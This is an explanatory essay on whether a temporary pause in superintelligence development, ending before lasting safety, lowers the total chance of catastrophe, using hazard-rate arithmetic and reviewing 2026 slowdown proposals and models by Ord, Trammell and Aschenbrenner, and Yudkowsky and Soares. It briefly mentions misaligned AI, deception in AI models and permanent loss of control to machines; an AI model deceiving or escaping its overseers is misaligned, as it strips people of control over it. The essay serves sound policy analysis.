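# Whether delaying AI catastrophe without reaching a secure state reduces total risk

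## The question and the quantities it involves

People who propose slowing or halting the development of advanced artificial intelligence usually fear a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover, such as a permanent loss of control to machines. Most proposals concern superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms people across a broad range of mental tasks. Many would slow or halt development only temporarily. Here, a delay means a slowdown or halt that ends before the world has reached lasting safety.

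Suppose governments agree to halt work on superintelligence for ten years, and the halt holds. Nobody deploys superintelligence in that time, so a catastrophe caused by it becomes very unlikely. Developers then pick up where they left off. The question is whether the halt has made catastrophe less likely overall or only delayed it. A sceptic will argue that the world faces the same danger in year eleven as it would have faced in year one. A supporter will answer that researchers used the ten years to make AI safer. The two can agree on every risk estimate for the first decade and still disagree about whether the halt did any good.

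The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how fast safety research moves. It also arises partly because "risk" can refer to several quantities, and a delay can raise some of them while lowering others.

### Hazard rate, cumulative hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. The condition matters because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so the world faces the risk in year thirty only if it got through the first twenty-nine years.

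Cumulative hazard, written H, is the hazard rate added up over time. At a steady 2% per year, H after ten years is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The chance of surviving those years is e to the power of minus H, where e is the constant 2.718:

chance of survival = e^(−H) = e^(−0.2) ≈ 81.9%

So the chance of catastrophe within the decade is about 18.1%, a little less than the 20% that simple addition gives. A year-by-year calculation gives nearly the same answer. The chance of surviving all ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 81.7%, which leaves an 18.3% chance of catastrophe. The two results differ slightly because the formula with e spreads the danger evenly through each year, while the year-by-year calculation applies it once at the end.

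H is useful because, unlike the probability of catastrophe, it can be added across periods. If the hazard rate is 2% a year for ten years and then 0.5% a year for twenty, H is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the chance of surviving all thirty years is e^(−0.3), or 74.1%.

H can be understood as the number of catastrophes one would expect if the world could start again after each. It is not a probability, so it can exceed 1. A century at 2% per year gives an H of 2, which corresponds to an 86.5% chance of catastrophe. When H is small, it nearly equals the probability, which makes the two easy to confuse. An H of 0.01, for example, corresponds to a 0.995% chance of catastrophe.

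A policy that removes a given amount of hazard lowers the chance of catastrophe by fewer percentage points when more hazard remains. Cutting H from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 18.1% to 9.5%, while cutting it from 2 to 1.9 lowers the chance only from 86.5% to 85.0%. Both cuts raise the chance of survival by the same proportion, about a tenth, but that adds fewer percentage points when H is 2 because the chance of survival is lower to begin with.

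Over an unlimited future, catastrophe is eventually certain if H grows without bound, however low the rate in any single year. If H levels off at a finite value, there is a real chance that catastrophe never happens. A ten-year halt removes hazard from the years it covers, but its effect on H over the whole future also depends on how it changes the hazard in later years. The argument that delay merely postpones the danger is a claim about those later years.

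### Three meanings of "total risk"

Someone who claims that a delay reduces total risk may mean the chance of catastrophe by a fixed date, say within ten years, or the chance that it ever happens. They may also mean the expected loss of life-years, which is the years of life people stand to lose, weighted by the probability of losing them.

A made-up case shows how much these can differ. Suppose all the danger comes from deploying superintelligence and none from the years spent waiting. Deployment has a 50% chance of killing everyone at once. It happens in year 5 without a halt, or in year 15 with a ten-year halt. Nobody learns anything useful about safety during the halt, so the chance remains 50%. If deployment goes well, it brings medical advances that add twenty years to the life of everyone still alive.

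Suppose a younger person has 40 years left to live without the new medicine, and an older person has 10. The table shows each person's expected loss relative to the best case, in which deployment comes in year 5 and goes well.

| Measure | No halt | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe within 10 years | 50% | 0% |
| Chance of catastrophe within 20 years | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that catastrophe ever happens | 50% | 50% |
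| Expected loss, younger person | 27.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Expected loss, older person | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The younger person would live 60 more years in the best case. Without a halt, this person lives either 5 or 60 more years, an average of 32.5. With the halt, the younger person lives either 15 or 60 more years, an average of 37.5, so the halt adds five years on average even though it does not make the catastrophe less likely. The older person would live 30 more years in the best case and averages 17.5 without a halt. With the halt, the older person dies in year 10, before either the catastrophe or the medicine arrives, and so loses 7.5 years on average.

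The halt looks best on the fixed-date measure, but only because the date is ten years away. With a date twenty years away, the whole improvement disappears. A promise that AI will cause no catastrophe this decade is therefore compatible with any level of danger afterwards. The life-years measure is weak in a different way, because someone has to decide whose years count. The table covers two people who already exist. A person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, would extend the sum to everyone now alive. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, so a catastrophe that prevents all those lives matters much more than a few years gained or lost by the present generation.

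Total risk means the probability that the catastrophe ever happens, unless otherwise stated. The real disagreement between the sceptic and the supporter of the ten-year halt is about this probability.

### What would count as a secure state

For total risk to be low, H has to stay small over the entire future. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term existential security for a condition in which risk is low and stays low. The yearly risk can either keep trending downward or remain extremely low and roughly stable. Neither requires zero risk, and the risk can occasionally rise as long as the long-run trend is down.

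Ord's numbers show why a low but constant risk is not enough. If humanity reduced its risk to 1% per century and held it there, the risk would be far below most estimates of the present danger, but humanity would still last only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, the risks for all future centuries would add up to 10%. H would then never rise much above 0.1, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be better than 90%.

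The stable version requires a far lower annual risk. If humanity could last a trillion years, until about when the last stars die, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to a total risk of about 1%.

Eventual catastrophe is avoidable only if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk were 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum, H, would grow without limit and catastrophe would be certain in the end. H would grow extremely slowly, however, reaching only about 0.14 after a million centuries. This exception therefore matters little in practice, but it is very important whether the risk falls at all once the present emergency is over.

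A halt can lower the yearly risk, but it cannot by itself keep it low. Suppose a halt holds the hazard rate at 0.1% a year for ten years, after which the rate returns to 2%. The decade adds 0.01 to H, and the first six months afterwards add another 0.01. A restraint that lasted until the world reached a secure state would be more than a delay, as would a permanent ban that held and kept the yearly risk low enough. The terms on which a restraint ends therefore matter at least as much as its length.

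### How the proposals of 2026 would end

The puzzle became a question about actual policies in June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic proposed giving the world the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) and social institutions could catch up. Some coverage overstated the proposal, including The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark ask for the means to carry out a pause, chiefly ways to verify that others have stopped, and expect that Anthropic would join one if other leading developers verifiably did. They note that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they leave all three open.

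In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The request leaves open when a slowdown should start or end.

The September commitments were firmer, but they concerned pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models but ruled out a halt to training or technical progress. He hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk endorsed the call (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI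 development*, 2026). By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was asking for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. The essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and its speed limits would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

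Two other proposals name an end point. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", in a passage that Sloan quotes in *Pacing consensus* (2026). This comes closest to making safety itself the end condition, though agreeing on a bar is easier than meeting it, and the total risk that remains would depend on how high the bar is. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040. It reasoned that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready, though a fixed date could arrive before the world is ready.

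At the United Nations in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", as Anthony Aguirre recounts in *Statement* (2026). Both are ongoing aims with no set period. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, went further and wanted an immediate halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, also with no end date.

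President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On September 29, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord imposes no delay. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

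On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban has no end condition, while the pause would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and review processes for safe development. The regulator might reach that point well before or well after the danger has fallen. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Even if it passed, the ban could turn out to be only a delay, because a later Congress could repeal it and developers in other countries would be free to continue unless the international agreements that the sponsors also want came into being.

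## The argument that delay only postpones the danger

The sceptic's case against a temporary halt rests on four premises:

1. The restraint will end.
2. The world will not have reached a secure state by then.
3. From that point the hazard will run the course it would have run anyway, only later.
4. What matters is the chance that the catastrophe ever happens.

If all four are true, a ten-year halt achieves nothing that matters, however well governments enforce it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) discusses a formal version of this idea, the economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which developing each risky technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of ending civilisation. Never running the most advanced experiments would lower the risk, but running them earlier or later would not. The paper makes this point about speeding technology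 up, and it applies equally to slowing it down.

The argument assumes that the restraint will end, leaving a later period in which the catastrophe could still happen. Most of the 2026 proposals accept this because they ask for temporary measures, and even a ban meant to be permanent can lapse. In *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?*, Michael Dickens (2020) expects nuclear disarmament treaties to break down over time and thinks most efforts to reduce existential risk will work only temporarily. He is about 60% confident in this and admits that he has no strong justification for it. He says AI safety might be an exception if a friendly AI could be expected to reduce every other existential risk too.

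The premise about the secure state rules out the happy case in which the restraint's end is harmless because safety came first.

The sceptic relies most heavily on the claim that the danger will resume unchanged after a pause. This is a much stronger claim than that the world will still be insecure. When a pause ends, the world may be far from safe but in less danger than it would have been at that point without the pause. For instance, researchers may have found better ways to detect deception in AI models, or governments may have trained inspectors. Showing that a pause would leave the problem unsolved therefore does not show that the pause would be useless.

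Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) against the sceptic's picture of a single pause after which the race "resumes unaltered". He would prefer restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with standards that developers must meet before they move to the next. He thinks that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

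The first three premises show at most that delay leaves total risk the same. They don't settle whether ten more years for everyone would be worth having for their own sake, so a conclusion about policy also requires the last premise.

### A ten-year pause in numbers

Suppose the hazard rate is 2% a year for 20 years and zero after that. This is an extreme version of the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the present period. The cumulative hazard H is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67.0%, and total risk is 33.0%.

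Now suppose that a ten-year pause starts at once and holds the hazard at zero. The same 20 dangerous years then run from year 10 to year 30, so H is still 0.4 and total risk is still 33.0%. The pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by year 20 to 18.1%, because the world has been through only ten of the dangerous years by then, but the chance rises to 33.0% by year 30.

Assuming zero hazard during the pause understates its risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that the choice is between different risky paths. Without superintelligence the world would still face some existential risk, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies emerge. Somebody might also break the pause. If these dangers together come to 0.2% a year, the pause adds 0.02 to H and total risk rises to 34.3%. The pause still makes catastrophe by year 20 much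 less likely, but it slightly raises the chance that catastrophe ever happens.

Finally, suppose the pause lowers the hazard in the 20 years after it from 2% to 1.5% a year. H is then 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32, and total risk falls to 27.4%.

| Case | H | Risk by year 20 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.40 | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Pause at zero hazard, then 2% a year | 0.40 | 18.1% | 33.0% |
| Pause at 0.2% a year, then 2% | 0.42 | 19.7% | 34.3% |
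| Pause at 0.2% a year, then 1.5% | 0.32 | 15.6% | 27.4% |

In the bottom row, the pause ended in a world that was far from secure, with a terrible hazard of 1.5% a year. Total risk still fell because the hazard did not return to its earlier path.

### The exact condition

The example can be put in general terms. Let W be the cumulative hazard endured while waiting. Let L₀ be the cumulative hazard that lies ahead today if there is no delay, and L₁ the cumulative hazard that lies ahead on the day the delay ends. With a delay, the world faces W + L₁ in all. Without one, it faces L₀. So, as long as L₀ is finite, the delay lowers total risk if and only if

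L₀ − L₁ > W

Delay reduces total risk only if it removes more hazard afterwards than is endured while waiting. In the bottom row of the table, the pause removes 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 of later hazard and adds 0.02 during the wait, for a net reduction of 0.08. The chance of survival grows by a factor of e^(0.08), or 1.083, from 67.0% to 72.6%.

If the hazard during a pause is 0.2% a year, the pause reduces total risk as long as it lowers the later hazard from 2% a year to below 1.9%. If the hazard during the pause is 1% a year, the later hazard has to fall below 1.5%. A pause could also raise total risk by making the later period more dangerous. If the later hazard rose to 2.5% a year, total risk would reach 40.5%, even with a hazard of only 0.2% a year during the pause.

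The condition that "the hazard falls afterwards" means that the hazard is lower after the delay than it would have been at the same stage without the delay. A stage is a point in the development of AI and of the dangers that come with it. It is easy to misread the condition as a comparison with the hazard before the delay. After a ten-year pause, the world reaches in year 15 the stage it would otherwise have reached in year 5, so the comparison is between the hazard in year 15 with the pause and the hazard in year 5 without it.

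Suppose, for instance, that without a pause the hazard would be 3% a year for ten years, 1% a year for another ten, and then zero, so H is again 0.4. A ten-year pause at zero hazard moves all of this back by ten years, and total risk is 33.0% with or without it. A supporter might credit the pause with the lower hazard in year 25, which is 1%, a third of what it was when the pause began. Without the pause, though, the hazard would have fallen to 1% ten years sooner.

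A critic can make the opposite mistake if they judge the pause by the hazard just after it ends. In the bottom row of the table, the pause lowers total risk by more than five percentage points, even though the hazard jumps from 0.2% to 1.5% on the day it ends. Comparing the same calendar year with and without the pause is also misleading. In year 25 the hazard is 1.5% with the pause and zero without it, but only because the world without a pause has by then either survived its dangerous years or suffered a catastrophe.

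Only one history happens, so nobody can observe the hazard at the same stage both with and without a delay. Estimates of L₀ − L₁ therefore depend on judgements about how people would use the delay, especially for safety work. Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove that risk entirely, each further year of waiting reduces total risk as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He finds it easy to believe that waiting would achieve this for years, though perhaps not for decades.

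Some of the more sweeping demands for a halt are harder to justify on the same figures. If misaligned AI posed only a 1% risk to begin with, ten years of waiting at 0.1% risk a year would add about as much risk as eliminating that 1% would remove. Carlsmith criticises advocates who favour restraint even at such low levels of risk without asking how fast safety is improving, and those who would lift a restraint only if given something like a formal proof of safety.

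### If the hazard never falls

All of this assumes that the dangerous period ends by itself. If the hazard stays at 2% a year forever, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

With an endless hazard of 2% a year, catastrophe comes after 50 years on average. A ten-year pause at zero hazard raises that to 60 years, or to 110 if the pause also halves the later hazard to 1% a year. Total risk is 100% in each case, so delay changes only the date. The sceptic can therefore accept that a pause would greatly reduce the later hazard and still argue that it would leave total risk unchanged. Only a change that made H finite would lower total risk. The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a related result about value. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper "High risk, low reward", his simplest model implies that removing all of this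 century's extinction risk is worth at most as much as the century itself.

Dickens illustrated a point about priorities by assuming a constant risk of extinction that never ends. At a 50% risk per century, he reasoned, humanity would last two centuries on average, and at 25% it would last four. Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk, replied in an August 2020 comment on the essay that a 50% risk in every century implies a chance of roughly 1 in 10^3000 that civilisation survives a million years, a typical span for a mammal species. Shulman called this absurd and blamed it on modelling the future with "infinite certainty in a constant hazard rate".

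The reply is strong because even moderate doubt about the constant rate restores the possibility that a delay matters. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the hazard will be 2% a year forever and that it will be 2% a year for 20 years and then zero. Total risk is the average of 100% and 33.0%, or 66.5%. Adding the pause, which carries a risk of 0.2% a year and lowers the later hazard to 1.5% a year in either case, reduces total risk to 63.7%. The pause doesn't change total risk if the hazard is endless, so the whole reduction comes from the possibility that it ends. For someone who gives that possibility only a 10% chance, total risk would still fall slightly, from 93.3% to 92.7%.

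Uncertainty also makes the expected hazard decline over time, even for someone who initially thinks a constant rate is quite likely. A world with a 2% annual hazard that never ends has a 13.5% chance of surviving its first century, while a world where that hazard ends after 20 years has a 67.0% chance. People who began with even odds between the two and lived through the century should therefore be 83% confident that the danger has passed, and their estimate of the current hazard should have dropped from 2% a year to about 0.3%. Shulman compared this to the economist Martin Weitzman's result that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods, because cases with higher rates contribute less and less to the calculation.

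Shulman gave a fuller answer in September 2022, in reply to the essay *The discount rate is not zero*. The essay gives three reasons to expect a lasting risk of catastrophe: old threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and causing a disaster keeps getting easier. It puts humanity's expected future at 8,200 years. Shulman objected that this reasoning requires "99%+++ credence" that civilisation will never reach a safe and stable condition. He thought it more than 50% likely to do so, for reasons that included cheap detection of biological threats, settlements in space, aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, and treaties that AI systems could enforce for billions of years. Another commenter doubted that aligned AI could fend off attacks so reliably and thought the risk from such attacks alone might be 1% to 5% per century. If that rate never fell, eventual catastrophe would again be certain.

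Shulman's argument shows that total risk is probably not fixed at 100%, but not that a delay would lower it. Some of his routes to safety depend on aligned AI, and a halt on advanced AI would probably delay those routes too.

Dickens reasonably replied that the constant rate was only an example and that a declining hazard could support the same conclusion. In his illustration, the risk is 10% this century and, if humanity survives, 90% over all later centuries combined, which makes the total 91%. A policy that removed this century's risk completely, and pushed none of it into the future, would lower the total only to 90%. Dickens did not think these figures were very likely to be right. Shulman, by contrast, cited Toby Ord's estimates as roughly one in six for this century and one in six for the rest of history. If the two risks are independent, the total is 30.6%, and removing this century's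 share lowers it to 16.7%. A temporary restraint can therefore have little effect on total risk, even if the hazard eventually falls, when most of the risk comes after the restraint ends.

### When a delay might have reached safety

The premise that a delay does not reach a secure state is true by definition. But a government that agrees to a restraint cannot know in advance whether it will only delay catastrophe or lead to a secure state, so a restraint that ends in failure may still have been a good bet.

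To judge the bet, suppose that each year there is a constant chance s of reaching security and a constant chance h of catastrophe, and that whichever comes first settles the matter for good. In any short stretch of time the two chances stand in the ratio s to h. Since that ratio never changes, security comes first with probability

s / (s + h)

In a restrained world where the chance of reaching security (s) is 1% a year and the chance of catastrophe (h) is 0.2%, security comes first with a probability of 1 / 1.2, or 83%. In an unrestrained world where both rates are 3%, the probability is 50%. The restrained world moves towards security a third as fast, but its annual risk of catastrophe is one-fifteenth as high. These rates are illustrative.

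If the restraint slows both rates equally, it changes only the timing. At 1.5% and 1.5% the probability is still 50%, and the average wait for an outcome doubles from about 17 years to 33. This would happen if progress on safety and progress towards danger came from the same work, so that nobody could stop one without stopping the other. The effect of a restraint therefore depends largely on whether useful safety research needs ever more capable AI systems to study. Carlsmith thinks the key goal of a restraint is to make room for alignment research on actual AI systems, including research that the systems do themselves. A restraint that achieved this would lower h by more than it lowered s.

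The 83% figure also assumes that the restraint lasts until the world reaches either security or catastrophe, which at those rates would take 83 years on average. A ten-year restraint has a 9.4% chance of reaching security, a 1.9% chance of ending in catastrophe, and an 88.7% chance of expiring before either happens. If both rates then return to 3%, the overall chance of reaching security is 53.8%, compared with 50% without the restraint. A 30-year restraint would raise it to 60.1%, and a 50-year restraint to 65.0%.

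At these rates, a ten-year restraint will most likely end with the world as dangerous as it was at the start. Even if it does, governments will have been right to choose restraint, because at the time it raised the chance of lasting safety by almost four percentage points.

Even a small chance of this kind matters in the earlier example, where the hazard is 2% a year for 20 years. The pause that costs 0.2% a year and leaves the later hazard unchanged raised total risk from 33.0% to 34.3%. Suppose there is also some chance that a world that survives the pause will be secure when it ends, with no hazard afterwards. A chance of about 4% is enough to cancel the cost. A chance of 10% brings total risk down to 31.1%. (When the later hazard is uncertain like this, the correct method is to average the chances of survival. Averaging H itself gives a slightly different answer.)

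### A long halt as a bridge

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a similar restraint on a much larger scale. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Their *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would commit states not to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The draft's preamble is compatible with that, since it refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions".

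Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the halt would be temporary. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also on the website, they say that given enough time, researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, or some rogue actor would get around the ban. They guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would require draconian control over what people think and do, and they would not want it even if it were possible.

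So they agree with the sceptic that the restraint will end, but not that it has to end in an insecure world. The halt is supposed to allow several decades for biotechnology to make some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, which could give those people a chance of building superintelligence safely at the first attempt. The authors think the main obstacle is that today's scientists depend on trial and error, which is no use when the first serious error kills everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?* adds that the enhanced researchers would not have to become superintelligent themselves, only clever enough to work out how to design a superintelligence deliberately instead of growing it through training, as developers do with today's systems. The authors expect conflicts within such a group to be manageable if its members start out visibly altruistic and their intelligence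 is enhanced slowly.

A constant s does not fit this plan. Anyone whose genes were edited before birth would need about two decades to become a researcher, so if the plan relied on such people, s would stay close to zero for a long time before rising. Suppose s is zero for the first 20 years of the halt and 3% a year after that, h is 0.2% a year throughout, and the world has a 50% chance of reaching security once the halt ends. A 40-year halt then gives a 68% chance of reaching security. A 20-year halt gives 48%, which is worse than no halt, because the world faces two decades of hazard and the halt ends just before s rises. A halt of this kind is therefore worth starting only if there is a fair chance of completing it.

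Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the even odds. They think catastrophe is almost certain without a halt, which makes a plan with a small chance of success much more attractive. If the world had only a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe without a halt, the 40-year halt would raise that chance to 45%. Even if the enhanced researchers had just a 0.5% chance of success each year, the halt would raise it to 13%. People who disagree about the halt may therefore agree about how likely it is to work and differ only about how likely catastrophe is without it.

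Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades. Many actors might be able to develop dangerous AI, new political leaders could take a country out of the agreement, and it is hard to verify that nobody is working on better algorithms. He adds that even enhanced researchers may at some point have to do alignment research on real AI systems. They would then face the familiar problems of doing this research safely and deciding when it is safe to go ahead.

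A note on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a reason to expect the hazard to rise during a long halt. Yudkowsky and Soares say there that people who studied existing language models would probably learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they learned enough to align it. Superintelligence would then become cheaper to build in secret with each decade, while the enhanced researchers were still growing up. With even odds of reaching security in the unrestrained world and a 3% yearly chance of success after year 20, raising the hazard during the halt from 0.2% to 1% a year would cut the 40-year halt's chance of reaching security from 68% to 52%.

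## Risk that grows with time spent in a dangerous state

Sceptics argue that a temporary halt achieves nothing. A harsher criticism is that it makes eventual catastrophe more likely, because the world spends more years in an already dangerous state.

This criticism rests on state risk, which is risk that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). For example, the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless someone learns to deflect it. Every year without a defence adds to the cumulative hazard H. Step risk, by contrast, comes from moving to a new condition, such as first deploying superintelligence, and need not grow with the time the move takes.

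Natural dangers would add very little extinction risk during a ten-year halt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the chance of human extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 per year, or about 0.001% over a decade. If waiting is dangerous, the danger must come from things people have made, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and the AI systems already in use.

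### More years at each level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn this into an argument against slowing down. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which covers everything people know how to do, whether dangerous or protective. A new level may be riskier than the last because it makes viruses easier to engineer, or safer because it brings better vaccines. The level rises without limit and never falls, so the world crosses each level exactly once.

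The usual way to find H is to add up the hazard over the years. Because the world crosses each level once, it is also possible to add it up over levels, multiplying the hazard at each level by the time spent there. If δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and dA/dt is the speed of progress, then

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × 1/(dA/dt) dA

In the second form, halving the speed of progress doubles the time the world spends at each level, and so doubles the hazard it accumulates there.

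Suppose the world has to cross three levels. The hazard is 0.5% a year at the first, 2% at the second, 0.5% at the third, and negligible after that. At the normal pace, each level takes ten years.

| Pace | H | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the normal pace | 0.15 | 13.9% |
| Normal pace | 0.30 | 25.9% |
| Half the normal pace | 0.60 | 45.1% |
| Normal pace, with a ten-year halt at the first level | 0.35 | 29.5% |
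| Normal pace, with a ten-year halt at the second level | 0.50 | 39.3% |

In this model, a delay leaves each later level exactly as dangerous as it would have been, so any halt raises total risk as long as H is finite.

Doubling the pace of progress cuts total risk by almost half, but people living through it could easily conclude that it increases total risk. The world reaches the most dangerous level in year 5 instead of year 10, and the chance of catastrophe by year 10 rises from 4.9% to 11.8%.

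If H grows without limit, a temporary change of pace does not change total risk, so in this model a delay either raises total risk or leaves it the same.

### Standing still forever and standing still for ten years

The same reasoning implies that permanent stagnation is fatal. If technology stops at a level where the hazard is 0.1% a year, H reaches 1 after a thousand years and 5 after five thousand, when the chance of having survived is 0.7%. H keeps growing as long as the hazard stays above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard was perhaps much lower then, but humanity would have to get through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

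This result depends on the stagnation lasting forever. Ten years at 0.1% a year adds only 0.01 to H. Even a very long stagnation can be fairly safe if the hazard is low enough. At 0.001% a year, catastrophe would take 100,000 years on average, and a thousand years of stagnation would add the same 0.01 to H.

The growth rate that minimises risk could be positive and still be well below the present one. Web Smith overlooks this in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business leaders. Smith quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's statement, in the December 2025 version of their paper, that the safest rate is positive as long as there is any state risk at all, and concludes that slowing technology usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. In the abstract of the same version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the safest rate as "typically positive" and add that it "may easily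 be high". Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but beyond it, slowing down would reduce total risk. The case against an AI halt therefore needs evidence about where current AI development stands relative to that rate, which a general model of growth cannot supply.

### How a richer society could buy safety

The first model gives no reason to expect the hazard ever to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that anyone who speeds up technology based on that model alone does so in "blind hope". They offer a second model to explain why the danger might pass.

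In this model, A is the most that society could consume at its current level of technology. Society actually consumes a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning profitable but dangerous processes or by paying for systems that detect new diseases. The hazard rate is

hazard = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce it. The authors' simulation sets α at 1 and β at 2. If x stays the same, doubling A doubles the hazard, so new technology always makes the world more dangerous by itself. But suppose society keeps its consumption where it was and spends the whole gain on safety. Then x halves, and the hazard changes by a factor of 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. Society can buy its way to safety like this only if β is greater than α.

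A planner decides how much consumption society gives up for safety by weighing consumption now against the future, which the planner may discount heavily. When society is poor, people badly need the extra consumption and have less to lose, so the planner gives up none of it and the hazard rises. As society grows richer, each extra dollar matters less and a catastrophe would destroy more. At some point the planner starts to give up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard begins to fall. Economists call a curve that rises and then falls a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution, which worsens as a country industrialises and may ease once it is rich.

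Whether the hazard falls fast enough to keep H finite depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of lasting survival. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly, and if γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. In both cases, catastrophe is certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a value from the macroeconomic literature.

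Growth can also be too slow to prevent catastrophe. With the simulation's numbers, if technology grew only as a power of time, the exponent would have to be greater than five for H to stay finite. A permanent slowdown to linear growth would therefore make catastrophe certain, though it might take an extremely long time.

### What ten years are worth in the simulation

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and places the present 75 years later. Technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is 0.1% a year today, keeps rising for about another 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

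Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology advances ten years overnight. The world skips the next decade's hazard, 0.011 in total, and everything after that happens ten years sooner. The chance of survival is multiplied by e^(0.011), an increase of about 1.1%, which raises it from the original 65% to roughly 65.7%.

On the same figures, a ten-year standstill in all technology at today's hazard would raise H by 0.01 and lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. A 65% chance of survival means total H is about 0.43, so the standstill would offset this added risk if it lowered all later hazard by just 2.3%.

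That requirement is easy to meet, but only if the improvement lasts. In the simulation, the hazard eventually declines by only about 0.4% a year, so more than nine-tenths of H comes after the peak. An improvement that wore off by the peak would have to cut the hazard until then by nearly a third to offset the risk added by the standstill. A lasting treaty could easily offset that risk, but better safety practices that developers soon forgot might well not.

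The authors chose some of the simulation's numbers to make the rise and fall of the hazard easy to see, so the 0.7 points figure is not a forecast. Waiting adds risk in proportion to the present hazard. At 1% a year, a ten-year standstill would add 0.1 to H and cut the chance of survival by about a tenth.

### Will the danger ever pass?

The argument that delay is harmful requires the time of perils hypothesis, because total risk can change only if the danger eventually subsides. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the hypothesis its best-known form in the 1990s, when he suggested that civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves and then either learn to limit its use or perish.

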